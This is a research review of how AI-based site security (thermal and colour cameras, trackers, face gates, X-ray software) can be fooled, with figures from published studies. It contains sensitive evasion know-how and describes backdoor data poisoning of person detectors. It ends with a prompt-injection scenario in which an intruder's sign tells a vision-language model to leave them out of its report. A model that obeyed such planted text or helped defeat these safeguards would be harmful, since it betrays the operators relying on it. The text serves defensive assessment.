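A thermal detector detects people as warm shapes against a cooler background. An attacker can change their shape by adding heat, insulating parts of the body, or covering them with a material that emits little heat radiation. The aim is to create a pattern of warm and cool areas that the detector doesn't recognise as a person.

*Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) describes an earlier board of small bulbs as the first physical attack on thermal pedestrian detectors. The researchers instead used clothing with insulating material in a pattern like a QR code, which hid the wearer from detectors at several angles. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* also describes wearable patches that make part of the body look hotter to the camera.

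Weather complicates all these designs because the contrast between covered and uncovered areas depends on the temperature of the air and the wearer. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) deals with this by simulating how clothing looks to a thermal camera at different times and places. The researchers build their three-dimensional model of the wearer from real thermal photographs.

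### Hiding from visible and thermal cameras together

A site could respond by pairing a colour camera with a thermal one. Sunlight gives an attacker one way to fool both with a single printed pattern, as Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed in *CDUPatch*. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones and become hotter. The researchers estimated a surface's temperature with this formula:

T_surface = (αG / εσ + T_air⁴)^¼

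α is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. G is the strength of the sunlight, ε is how readily the surface gives off heat, and σ is a physical constant. Long and colleagues trained a small network to predict the thermal image from the printed colours, so that they could design the pattern for both cameras at once. In simulation, the pattern hid 74% of vehicles from a thermal YOLOv5 detector, compared with 21% for a pattern designed without the heat prediction.

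The tests used vehicles seen from drones, so the figures may not apply to people at a fence. The method should fail at night because, without sunlight, G is zero and the formula gives every colour the temperature of the air.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, one of the 2026 clothing papers mentioned earlier, describes a shirt and trousers that avoid this dependence on the sun. Each small square of the clothing has either a printed colour, which affects the visible camera, or a material that gives off little heat, which affects the thermal one. Software chooses between the two for every square and also chooses the colours. At each step, it kept that choice fixed for a random 70% of the squares and adjusted the colours there, while reconsidering the choice for the rest.

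The researchers filmed five volunteers from all sides, 2 to 15 metres away, between morning and nightfall. They took 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos. They tested a separate detector for each camera, as well as detectors that combined the two cameras' data by merging the pictures themselves (early fusion), the features the network extracts from them (middle fusion) or the finished detections (late fusion).

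| Clothing | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | Visible alone | Thermal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 20% | 15% | 9% | 12% |
| Random pattern of both materials | 16% | 22% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| Earlier visible-thermal patch | 33% | 33% | 28% | 21% | 22% |
| New clothing | 74% | 77% | 79% | 61% | 64% |

The figures show how often each detector missed the wearer. The detectors that combined the cameras missed the wearer more often than the separate detectors did. But the separate detectors were a newer model, so combining the cameras may not be the cause.

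If a site raises an alarm when either of two separate detectors finds someone, an intruder avoids the alarm only if both miss them. The table doesn't show how often that happened. Given miss rates of 61% and 64%, both could have missed the wearer in as few as 26% of image pairs or as many as 61%. If the misses were independent, the figure would be 39%.

The attacker also benefits from knowing how the site combines its cameras. In simulation, patterns designed on a single fused detector hid at most 1% of people from the separate detectors. A pattern designed on all four arrangements hid 96% of people, and it hid 76% to 99% from detectors the researchers had not used to design it.

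A garment that always shows its pattern may attract a guard's attention before the wearer reaches the fence. Long, Jiang and colleagues addressed this in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) with a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer turns on its heating. A dye then becomes transparent and reveals a colour pattern, while the shape of the heated areas affects the thermal camera. The full change takes about 50 seconds.

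In simulation, the patterns succeeded 80% to 89% of the time against four thermal detectors on one set of images, but 38% to 54% of the time against visible-light detectors on another. The abstract reports a success rate above 80% in real surroundings. The main paper supports this with example scenes from a lift, a room, a shopping centre and a street, but gives no count of trials. Long and colleagues found that, against visible-light detectors, the shirt stopped working well beyond 30 metres and worked only within a viewing angle of 35 degrees. The dye changes between 28 and 32 °C, so the pattern might appear without heating on a hot day.

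Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that this kind of clothing also makes testing harder. A system may seem reliable when tested on someone in a black T-shirt, then fail once the wearer switches the pattern on.

### How a tracker links detections

The other main support for the layered view is evidence gathered over time, which depends on how reliably a tracker links a person's detections from one frame to the next.

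Most trackers predict where each person they are following will appear next, assuming that the person keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction. They measure the mismatch between each prediction and each new box from the detector, often as 1 minus the overlap, then choose the set of matches with the smallest total mismatch. Some trackers also compare people's appearance.

Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, fooled this process without any pattern. Suppose an intruder hurries up behind an employee and stops abruptly. The tracker predicts that the intruder will keep moving, which puts the predicted position close to the employee's. The table shows an invented example with boxes of equal size, 50 pixels wide and level with one another.

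| New box | Compared with the employee's predicted box | Compared with the intruder's predicted box |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 5 pixels apart, mismatch 0.18 | 5 pixels apart, mismatch 0.18 |
| Intruder | 15 pixels apart, mismatch 0.46 | 25 pixels apart, mismatch 0.67 |

Keeping the right identities gives a total mismatch of 0.18 + 0.67, or 0.85. Swapping them gives 0.18 + 0.46, or 0.64, so the tracker swaps them. From then on, it tracks the employee under the intruder's identity.

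In simulation, Wang and colleagues calculated the attacker's movements step by step and succeeded every time against SORT, a simple tracker whose workings they knew. The same movements succeeded up to 93% of the time against five other trackers. In the real world, people who followed simpler rules, such as speeding up or stopping near the target, succeeded up to 45% of the time.

This attack needs another person nearby, so a lone climber at night can't use it. It also doesn't defeat a rule such as "any person inside the fence", because the detector still finds both people. The attack is more dangerous at a busy site where an operator has marked one person as suspicious, or where the software ignores people it has already linked to an employee's badge.

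A printed pattern can also confuse a tracker. In *PapMOT*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a patch that makes the detector draw a false "person" box overlapping the real one. The tracker may then attach the person's identity to the false box and assign the real person a new identity. The researchers optimized the patch to produce false boxes that closely match the real box in position and size, and to lower the real person's scores.

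In digital tests on one set of street videos, the new patch caused a tracker called ByteTrack to switch people's identities at 79.5% of the maximum the researchers defined. The 2019 patch, which was designed to hide people rather than confuse trackers, reached only 7.4%. In a filmed example, a person carrying the new patch lost their original identity within 30 frames. Plain black and white boards of the same size did not have this effect. But the three patches that Long and colleagues tested worked only between 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera, and generally had to be turned no more than about 15 degrees away from it.

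The false boxes would still set off an alarm that triggers on any detected person, so the patch helps an intruder mainly where a rule requires one unbroken track lasting several seconds.

To make a tracker lose someone, an attacker has to suppress nearly every detection. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a hiding attack must succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to affect tracking. At 10 frames a second, that allows about one detection in six seconds. The filmed clothing in this section falls well short of a 98% success rate on average. The requirement depends on how long the tracker keeps a track after detections stop. ByteTrack also uses low-scoring boxes to continue a track, so lowering a person's detection score may not be enough to end the track.

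### When an alarm rule helps the intruder

A tracker gives the site more evidence, but how much of it counts toward an alarm depends on the alarm rule. Suppose a pattern reduces the chance of detection to 10% in each frame, and the intruder is in view for 250 frames, or 25 seconds at 10 frames a second. If the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the intruder in all 250 is 0.9²⁵⁰, or about 4 in a trillion.

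A site that raised an alarm at every detection would also react to many branches and shadows, so its staff might require at least 5 detections in a window of 10 frames. If each frame has a 10% chance of a detection, the chance of exactly 5 is 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.15%. Adding the chances of 6 to 10 detections gives 0.16%. Over 25 separate windows, the chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.9984²⁵, or about 4%.

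| Chance of detection in each frame | At least 1 detection in 250 frames | 5 or more in one window of 10 | An alarm in 25 separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a moving branch) | 92% | under 0.00001% | under 0.0001% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 0.16% | 4% |
| 20% | almost 100% | 3.3% | 57% |
| 30% | almost 100% | 15% | 98% |
| 90% (ordinary clothing) | almost 100% | 99.99% | almost 100% |

The rule filters out branches well and still catches people in ordinary clothing, but it also discards the scattered detections that would have revealed the patterned intruder. Software that checks the latest 10 frames after every new frame has more chances to raise an alarm, but the chance that it does so for an intruder detected in 10% of frames is at most about 16%.

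Small differences between patterns matter a great deal under this rule. The best filmed result against a detector that combined visible and thermal images was a miss rate of 79%, or a 21% chance of detection in each frame. On these assumptions, the wearer would set off the alarm more often than not, while someone wearing a pattern that hid them in 90% of frames would usually avoid it.

Real frames are not independent. Detections tend to come in runs because frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same pose, light and angle. If all 25 expected detections came in a single run as the intruder turned sideways, the 5-in-10 rule would certainly raise the alarm. At the other extreme, the detector might find one intruder in ten in every frame and never detect the other nine. Both rules would then catch only 10% of intruders, however long they stayed in view. A site can only find out where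 it falls between these extremes by recording complete intrusion attempts.

The site could also keep the strict rule for sounding a siren and use a looser one for sending an operator a picture. For example, if the frames were independent, a rule requiring 5 detections anywhere in 250 frames would almost certainly catch the intruder who is detected in 10% of frames. But a branch detected in 1% of frames would also trigger it about one time in nine, so the operator would have more pictures to check.

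### Interfering with the sensor itself

An attacker can also disturb a sensor without carrying a pattern. Strong light, including near-infrared light that guards can't see, can wash out a camera's picture. Niu and colleagues mention earlier devices, worn on the face, that used near-infrared light to prevent face detection. Wang and colleagues describe a projector attack that took control of a tracker following a single object, though the attack needed dark surroundings. Sound can shake the parts that stabilize the picture in some cameras, and electromagnetic signals can disturb a sensor's electronics or cables.

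These methods usually depend on the attacker's distance and position and on the particular device. They may also leave a white, blurred or noisy picture, which software can report as a fault. Whether that helps the intruder depends on how quickly the guards respond to a faulty camera.

### Combinations that remain untested

In filmed tests, the attacks in this section defeated only one pair of different sensors together, visible and thermal cameras. No study tested the same outfit against visible, near-infrared and thermal cameras. None combined clothing designed to fool visible and thermal cameras with an attack on a tracker, and none measured whether the wearer would trigger a time-based alarm.

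The studies also did not test attacks on cameras combined with radar, microphones or a fence vibration sensor. The review by Dela Cruz and colleagues describes no such attack, but it concentrates on cameras and tracking, so one may have been published elsewhere. There is better reason to expect these sensors to help because they don't rely on the wearer's appearance or warmth.

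## Whether face recognition gates and X-ray screening can be deceived

A camera at a fence has to detect anyone who enters. A face reader at a gate has to check whether a person is on the list of people allowed in, and X-ray software has to detect weapons in bags.

Deception is harder at a gate in one way, because visitors stand close to the camera, one at a time, often under lighting chosen by the site. The gate camera can therefore capture details that a fence camera would miss, such as the edge of a mask. But attackers also know where the camera is and how their face will appear to it, which makes practice at home on a similar reader more realistic.

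An attacker may also get more than one try. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out that criminals who attack online identity checks can repeat their attempts cheaply and in private. A guard at a gate would probably stop a visitor who kept failing, but an attacker might get many attempts at an unwatched side door unless the system locks after the first few.

### Glasses, patches and printed faces

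The best-known adversarial accessory is a pair of printed spectacle frames like those in NIST's catalogue. In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) used software to calculate the pattern on the frames. Boing Boing (2016) reports that they used about 40 photographs of each person they imitated, and that a man wearing the glasses passed as the actress Milla Jovovich with 87.87% accuracy. The researchers had built the recognition system themselves and studied mainly white-box attacks, so they knew far more about it than most intruders would know about a gate.

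*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes impersonation from dodging, in which the attacker only tries to avoid being recognised. Dodging can get a banned visitor past a camera that compares faces with a watch list, but it doesn't get an attacker through a gate that opens only for employees.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the stronger recent results for dodging, a grey patch that anyone can wear on the forehead. The design software started with a blank patch. In each round it tried 32 random soft-edged spots and kept the one that most reduced the similarity between the wearer's face and an ordinary photograph of the same person. It used only the similarity scores from a face recognition model called ArcFace and had no access to the model's internals.

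The researchers then pasted the patch onto a public collection of face photographs. They had not used FaceNet or SphereFace to design the patch. The table shows how often each covering reduced the similarity below the match threshold.

| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Strip of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
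| Designed patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The designed patch made a large difference against ArcFace, but a strip copied from someone else's photograph, with no calculation, produced most of the same effect against FaceNet.

Ten people also wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera and moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. These filmed results cover only the designed patch, so they don't show how often a plain one would have caused misidentification. The paper reports outdoor results but describes the test as indoor when discussing its limitations.

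Designing the patch took at least 10,000 comparisons. At five seconds each, an attacker would have to stand at a gate for about 14 hours, and most gates show only whether the door opens, not a similarity score. As at a fence, the attacker would have to design the patch on another model and rely on it also working on the real system.

Printed three-dimensional faces have come closer to defeating real access control systems. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called AT3D that got past two such systems, two mobile systems and four commercial services for detecting fake faces. Its designers adjusted the few numbers that control a standard computer model of a face, instead of moving every point on its surface. This made it easier to find a shape that worked, and helped that shape work on systems they had not studied. But *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that such attacks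 often require special equipment or a new design for each identity. A guard might well notice a printed face, too.

Some door readers use near-infrared light, which removes much of the colour that a printed pattern relies on. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) says attacks designed for visible light transfer poorly to these readers, though it also describes glasses from earlier work that were designed for near-infrared.

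Attackers can also add a second face without wearing anything special. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion in which angled glass reflects a hidden image into the audience's view. The reflection mixes another face with the attacker's own before the light reaches the camera. The paper reports a high success rate against five openly available face recognition models, and reports that the attack can also evade software designed to detect masks and photographs. The attacker would still have to put the reflecting surface between their face and the camera, which is much easier at home than at a staffed gate.

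### How laboratories test for photographs and masks

A face matcher identifies whose face is in a picture, so it may correctly match a good photograph of an employee. Sites use separate software, called presentation-attack detection or liveness detection, to check whether a live person is present. Passive versions analyze only the picture, while active versions require an action from the visitor, such as blinking or turning their head.

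Laboratories report two error rates for this software. The attack presentation classification error rate, or miss rate, is the share of attacks that it accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate, or false rejection rate, is the share of genuine people that it mistakes for attacks. Lowering one rate usually raises the other.

NIST tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation attack, and the best algorithm often differs from row to row. NIST kept some attack types secret because few developers could detect them well.

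| Type of attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine people are rejected | Genuine people rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

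The results for photographs are good partly because the edge of the paper or the hands holding it are visible. The result for silicone masks is based on only 207 images and comes from the best of 82 algorithms, chosen on those same images, so a site should expect a worse result.

Ngan and colleagues give automated gates as an example of where an owner would limit false rejections first, because attacks are rare and queues are common. At a gate with 5,000 entries a day, a 1% false rejection rate stops 50 genuine people. Catching 99% of the type 4 attacks would mean stopping about 1,000 genuine people a day, which few sites would accept.

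NIST tested software on ordinary colour images, without extra sensors or instructions to the visitor, so a gate can have protection that NIST did not test. Its owner can add a depth sensor, for example, which should expose a flat photograph.

In 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published a newer comparison based on tests with consumer smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 passive systems met the required threshold for missed attacks, compared with three of six active systems. The successful passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine people. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine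 people and took 23 seconds on average, which would be slow for a busy entrance.

Even a low miss rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.7% chance of getting past Paravision's check each time would have a 29% chance of getting past it at least once in 20 attempts. A limit of three attempts would reduce that to 5%. The chance over 20 attempts is probably lower, because a mask that fails once will often fail again. The face would also have to match an employee's.

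Lighting affects these systems too. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers with three smartphones and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine people. In office light, seven of the nine rejected less than 3% on every phone. Only four stayed below 3% when an app took the pictures automatically, and only one did in near darkness. One system that rejected nobody in office light rejected 66% of people in near darkness on its worst phone.

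Howard and colleagues measured only how often the system falsely rejected genuine people, so their results don't show whether darkness helps a mask get through. A gate's owner can also install a better lamp. But if the lamp failed, or an attacker broke it, the system might turn away so many employees that guards would start letting people in by hand.

Certification tests are often much smaller. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes a laboratory test of one product with 100 attacks and 40 genuine attempts by eight people. A product that stopped all 100 attacks could plausibly still have a true miss rate as high as 3%, and one that accepted all 40 genuine attempts could still have a false rejection rate of about 7%.

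### Why detecting a mask does not detect injected video

Presentation-attack detection looks for signs of something artificial in front of the lens, such as the edge of a photograph, the glow of a screen or the texture of silicone. In video injection, the attacker puts nothing in front of the lens and instead replaces the camera's feed with other footage. If that footage is a real recording of the employee, it contains none of these signs. A request to blink or turn may expose an old recording, but not a face-swap program that puts the employee's face onto the attacker's live movements.

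SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that researchers at iProov, a company that sells face verification, passed liveness checks on phones in a test environment and completed an identity check under a false name. They used widely available face-swap tools and software that imitates a phone's camera. The test shows that the attack is possible, but it didn't measure how often the attack would succeed against other companies' products.

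The main known criminal example comes from China and appears in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023) records that two people began the scheme in 2018 and used it to enter the Shanghai government's tax system. They set up a shell company and issued false invoices to supposed clients.

The criminals bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS record, says they then generated a video and showed it to the face recognition service through a virtual camera app. The service accepted the video as the person they were impersonating.

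The amount they gained is uncertain. MITRE (2023) refers to losses of more than $77 million, and AVID says the pair collected $77 million. But the *South China Morning Post* gives $76.2 million as the value of the false invoices, which may not be the amount the criminals received.

This case involved a remote identity check, so the attackers never had to appear in front of a camera that someone else controlled. To inject images at a gate, they would first need an ordinary break-in to reach the reader, its cable or the server behind it. Although AVID files the case under adversarial examples, it gives little support to the view that crafted patterns are the main danger. The criminals used photographs of real people and a false camera, with no pattern designed to confuse the model.

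Remote checks could still affect a building's security if employees enroll their faces by phone. An attacker who passed the check as an employee might be able to register their own face under that employee's name. They could then walk through the gate without a disguise, and the gate's mask detector would correctly detect a live person.

Independent testing for injection attacks is newer than testing for masks. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the laboratory iBeta began offering tests based on a European specification. An international standard is due in 2027. Until such tests are common, a certificate for detecting photographs and masks gives a buyer little information about whether a system can detect injection attacks.

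### Hiding a knife from X-ray software

A printed pattern is useless against an X-ray scanner because the rays pass through the ink. The picture depends mainly on what an object is made of and how thick it is:

I = I₀ × e^(−μx)

I₀ is the strength of the rays before they reach the object, and I is their strength after they pass through it. x is the thickness of the material, and μ is how strongly it absorbs the rays. If one centimetre of a material lets half the rays through, two centimetres let through a quarter. The scanner's software shows these differences in absorption as colours on the screen.

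In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) changed the shape of small metal objects instead of their colour. They simulated how an object would look in a scan, then adjusted its shape to make a detector misclassify a nearby knife or pair of scissors. Their software also searched for the position in the bag where the objects would most disrupt detection without covering the prohibited item. They reasoned that inspectors would not let a traveller scan a bag repeatedly to test a design, so they developed the objects using their own detector and relied on them also fooling others.

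In simulation, the attack reduced the average precision of DOAM, a detector built for X-ray images, from 74% to 23%. Metal objects without the calculated shapes and positions reduced it only to 68%, so clutter alone did not cause the drop.

For the physical test, the researchers printed 16 objects and made 80 scans on a commercial scanner of the kind used at stations and airports. The manufacturer's detection software is secret, so they trained their own detectors. The table shows the average precision of two of them.

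| Metal objects in the bag | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 95% |
| In the calculated position | 33% | 25% |
| Slightly moved or turned | 51% | 57% |
| In a random position | 76% | 76% |

The attack transferred well to Faster R-CNN. However, moving or turning the objects slightly removed much of the attack's effect, and a traveller can't fully control how a bag's contents settle on the way to the scanner. The shapes were also calculated for a single view from above, so a scanner that records the bag from a second direction should be harder to fool.

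These figures don't show how many bags would have passed inspection. Liu and colleagues mainly tried to make the detector mislabel items, and counted any wrong label as a success. They treated making an item disappear from the results as a separate, harder aim. If the software calls a folding knife a pair of scissors, its average precision falls, but an inspector will still open the bag. The effect also varied between items. With the objects in the calculated position, DOAM's average precision fell from 98% to 18% for folding knives, but only from 84% to 66% for scissors.

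A human inspector viewing the same image has a good chance of noticing a knife the software missed, because the metal objects don't cover it. The objects may also look odd enough to make the inspector open the bag. The physical test measured only the software's results, so the benefit of human screening has to be estimated. Suppose the software normally finds 90% of knives and the attack reduces this to 30%, while an inspector recognises 80% of the knives in the images they examine. If the software's and the inspector's mistakes are independent, the share of knives they find together depends on which images the inspector sees.

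| How the site uses its inspectors | Knives missed normally | Knives missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| They examine every image | 2% | 14% |
| They examine only images the software has flagged | 28% | 76% |

An inspector who sees every image but looks mainly where the software has drawn a box would probably fall somewhere between the two.

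## Whether AI models add weaknesses that ordinary security does not remove

In the attacks described so far, someone either deceives a sound model or breaks into the equipment around it. People who consider ordinary hacking the greater danger can argue that the model needs no special treatment because it is a file on a computer, so an owner who installs updates, sets strong passwords and keeps the security network off the internet has protected the model too.

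Properly securing data prevents most attacks on AI data and models, but some threats need more sophisticated protection, according to *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020), written for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research. A site can lock down every device and still install a model that someone corrupted during training. An attacker can also study a copy of the model away from the site, or show a camera text that a language model takes as an instruction.

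### A detector that misses anyone in one T-shirt

A detector learns to find people from photographs in which someone has drawn a box around each person. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used these boxes to create a backdoor. They bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it for about $3.50 and filmed volunteers wearing it or the same shirt in black or yellow. In each picture, they drew boxes around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. They added 502 of these pictures to about 14,000 ordinary ones, making up about 3% of the training data.

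During training, software adjusts the detector whenever its boxes differ from the ones people drew. The software rewards the detector for finding a person in a black shirt and penalises it for finding the person in the blue one. After many rounds, the detector produces no "person" box when blue cloth and the bear appear together.

Ma and colleagues later added 50 more altered pictures, taken in poor light or from farther away. They then filmed new people in the blue shirt and measured the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

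| Setting | Greatest distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 2 m | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| Corridor | 5 m | 98% | 100% | 91% |
| Camera moving around the wearer | 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open ground | 7 m | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Car park entrance | 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sports court with more than 10 people | 10 m | 100% | 99% | 100% |

In several 11- or 12-second clips, none of the three detectors found the wearer in any frame. Zhou and colleagues' outfit, which has to fool an unaltered detector, often failed to hide its wearer for even three seconds.

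The trigger works only when the camera can see it. In one clip, people walked away from the camera, so the bear was hidden and the detectors found the wearer. The table also seems to leave out some frames in which the bear was hidden. It gives CenterNet a score of 100% for a clip in which the wearer turned a full circle, although Ma and colleagues write that the detectors found the wearer when the bear was out of sight. They filmed with a phone, at distances of 10 metres or less.

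### What the attacker has to control

Altering the pictures alone corrupted the three detectors in the table but mostly failed against Faster R-CNN, which missed the wearer in only 14% of frames on average. Faster R-CNN trains on a small random sample of boxes from each picture, and boxes on the unmarked person are seldom in that sample. Ma and colleagues raised the miss rate to 94% by changing the training procedure to select those boxes as examples of background. A company hired to train the detector could make this change, but someone who only supplied photographs could not.

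The attacker doesn't need to alter much of the data. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that a clothing pattern had a success rate of 58% when 1% of the training data was altered, 78% at 2%, 85% at 5% and 90% at 50%. An owner who found and removed half the altered pictures in a 2% attack might still have a detector that missed the wearer more than half the time.

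Physical triggers can fail when the light or viewing angle changes, as *CIS-BA* (2025) points out, but an attacker can prepare for this. In Ma and colleagues' tests, 50 extra pictures raised the average success rate against YOLOv3 from 86% to 98%.

The trigger's position matters too. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained a transformer-based detector on pictures that always had the trigger in the top left corner. When they moved the trigger around the picture, the attack succeeded about 4% of the time on average. They then used a mug as the trigger and trained the detector on it at many sizes, positions and angles. In the camera picture described earlier, a mug 10 centimetres wide would cover about 5 pixels at 20 metres, so clothing is a more plausible trigger at a fence.

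Some published success rates are also too high. *BadDet+* (2026) criticises studies that count an attack as successful whenever the detector gives an object the attacker's chosen label, even if it also keeps the correct one. If a detector labelled a climber as both a person and a traffic light, an alarm set to respond to any person inside the fence would still go off. This criticism applies less to Ma and colleagues because they counted the frames in which the detector had no matching box for the wearer.

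### Why acceptance tests miss the fault

An owner would normally test a new detector on photographs or staged intrusions before accepting it. The detectors that Ma and colleagues altered would pass such a test. On a standard set of test pictures, YOLOv3's average precision was 86.2% without the backdoor and 86.1% with it. CenterNet's was 76.5% in both cases, and YOLOv4's rose slightly with the backdoor.

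Running more staged intrusions doesn't help if nobody in them wears the trigger. A detector can pass 10,000 such tests and still miss an intruder who does wear it. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because the altered detectors still found people who wore the same bear shirt in other colours. A tester who tried the shirt in red would not have discovered the trigger.

Ordinary software checks can also miss a backdoor in a model. A digital signature shows that a model file is the one its supplier issued, but the supplier may have unknowingly trained the model on altered pictures. A reviewer looking for malicious instructions in the code would not find the backdoor, because it is spread across the detector's numerical settings.

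A guard may not notice the trigger, because it can be ordinary clothing. SINTRA gives the example of a model that ignores people carrying weapons only if they also wear a neon green sweater and red trousers.

### Finding or weakening a backdoor

The owner or supplier can inspect the training data. The fault is visible in Ma and colleagues' pictures, because a person stands in plain view with no box around them. But checking thousands of pictures is tedious, and reviewers may dismiss a few missing boxes as ordinary mistakes. *TransCAB* (2022) describes a T-shirt backdoor that leaves the annotations clean, so a search for missing boxes would not reveal it.

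Retraining the detector on clean pictures weakens a backdoor even if nobody has found it. Ma and colleagues retrained their backdoored CenterNet detector on new pictures, as an owner might to make it recognise elephants and stop signs too. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 79%, while the detector's normal accuracy hardly changed.

If the frames were independent, that reduction could raise the chance of an alarm from almost zero to more than half under the 5-in-10 alarm rule described earlier.

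Researchers are also developing ways to recognise a corrupted model. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) looks for changes in the candidate boxes before the software removes duplicates. Its test set contains 72 clean models and 216 with backdoors that make objects disappear, change their labels or create false detections. The triggers came from a predefined range of patterns, sizes and positions, so an attacker could use one that the test did not cover.

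A site can also limit the damage without finding the backdoor. A second detector from another supplier, trained on different data, would probably not respond to the same trigger, and a fence vibration sensor would react to a climber regardless of what shirt they wore.

### How an attacker can copy a model

An attacker who obtains a copy of the site's detector can design a pattern directly against it, without relying on a pattern designed against a different model to transfer.

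If a detector runs inside a camera that anyone can buy, an attacker may be able to buy one and extract the model. In *AI'll Be Watching You* (2024), Tracey, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer used software flaws to take control of inexpensive Wyze home cameras they owned. They found the person detector inside one of the camera's program files and worked out how its layers were arranged. A settings file contained its confidence thresholds, which they noted would help in designing adversarial patches.

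Wyze fixed one of the flaws in January 2024, before the researchers could report it. The researchers had not updated their own camera, so they could still use the flaw to study the camera. An attacker could do the same with any camera that lacks the update and runs a similar model, so updating the cameras at a site protects them but doesn't keep the model secret.

The researchers also fooled the detector with a large picture of a dog held below a person's chin, according to SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024). The picture lowered the "person" score enough to prevent an alert, although the camera did report the dog. In another demonstration, they altered the camera's software so that it identified a face as a box, an attack that would require control of the victim's camera. They described the work as too impractical to threaten camera owners. It is therefore better evidence that outsiders can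 study a camera's model than that burglars will do so.

Other devices have the same weakness. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted a model that detects sensitive images on Android phones and manipulated it to bypass the detection. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct a model from the compiled program that runs it on a device. They note that this can help attackers design white-box attacks and help defenders look for backdoors.

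Attackers can also imitate a model without opening the device. They send it many pictures, record its outputs and train their own model to reproduce them. The imitation may have a different internal structure, but the attacker can see all of it and use it to calculate a pattern. In *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (2022), Spirito, Gomez and colleagues built imitations of models that interpret data from a nuclear reactor simulator, and some closely matched the originals' predictions. These models read plant measurements rather than pictures, so the result doesn't show how many queries it would take to imitate a camera detector.

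Imitating a model is practical only where an attacker can make enough queries. If an imitation needs 100,000 answers, a cloud service that accepts ten pictures a second would provide them in less than three hours, but a limit of 1,000 a day would extend this to 100 days. At a fence, each query might require someone to walk past the camera. A service can make imitation harder by limiting queries and returning only "person" or "no person" instead of an exact score.

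Manufacturers can encrypt the stored model and make it harder to run unauthorised software on the camera. These are ordinary security measures, but the manufacturer has to build them into every camera it sells, because the site's own passwords don't protect a camera in the attacker's house.

### Words in front of the camera

Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It might describe a scene for an operator, search a week of recordings for "a man with a ladder", or suggest sending a guard to check the north gate. For these tasks, the model has to read signs, labels and badges, and prompt injection exploits that ability.

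Suppose the staff have told the model to report anyone in the yard after ten at night. An intruder carries a sign saying that its holder is taking part in a drill and that the system should not file a report. The model receives the staff's instruction and the words on the sign in the same input. If it treats the sign as an instruction too, it may describe the yard as empty or leave the intruder out of its report.

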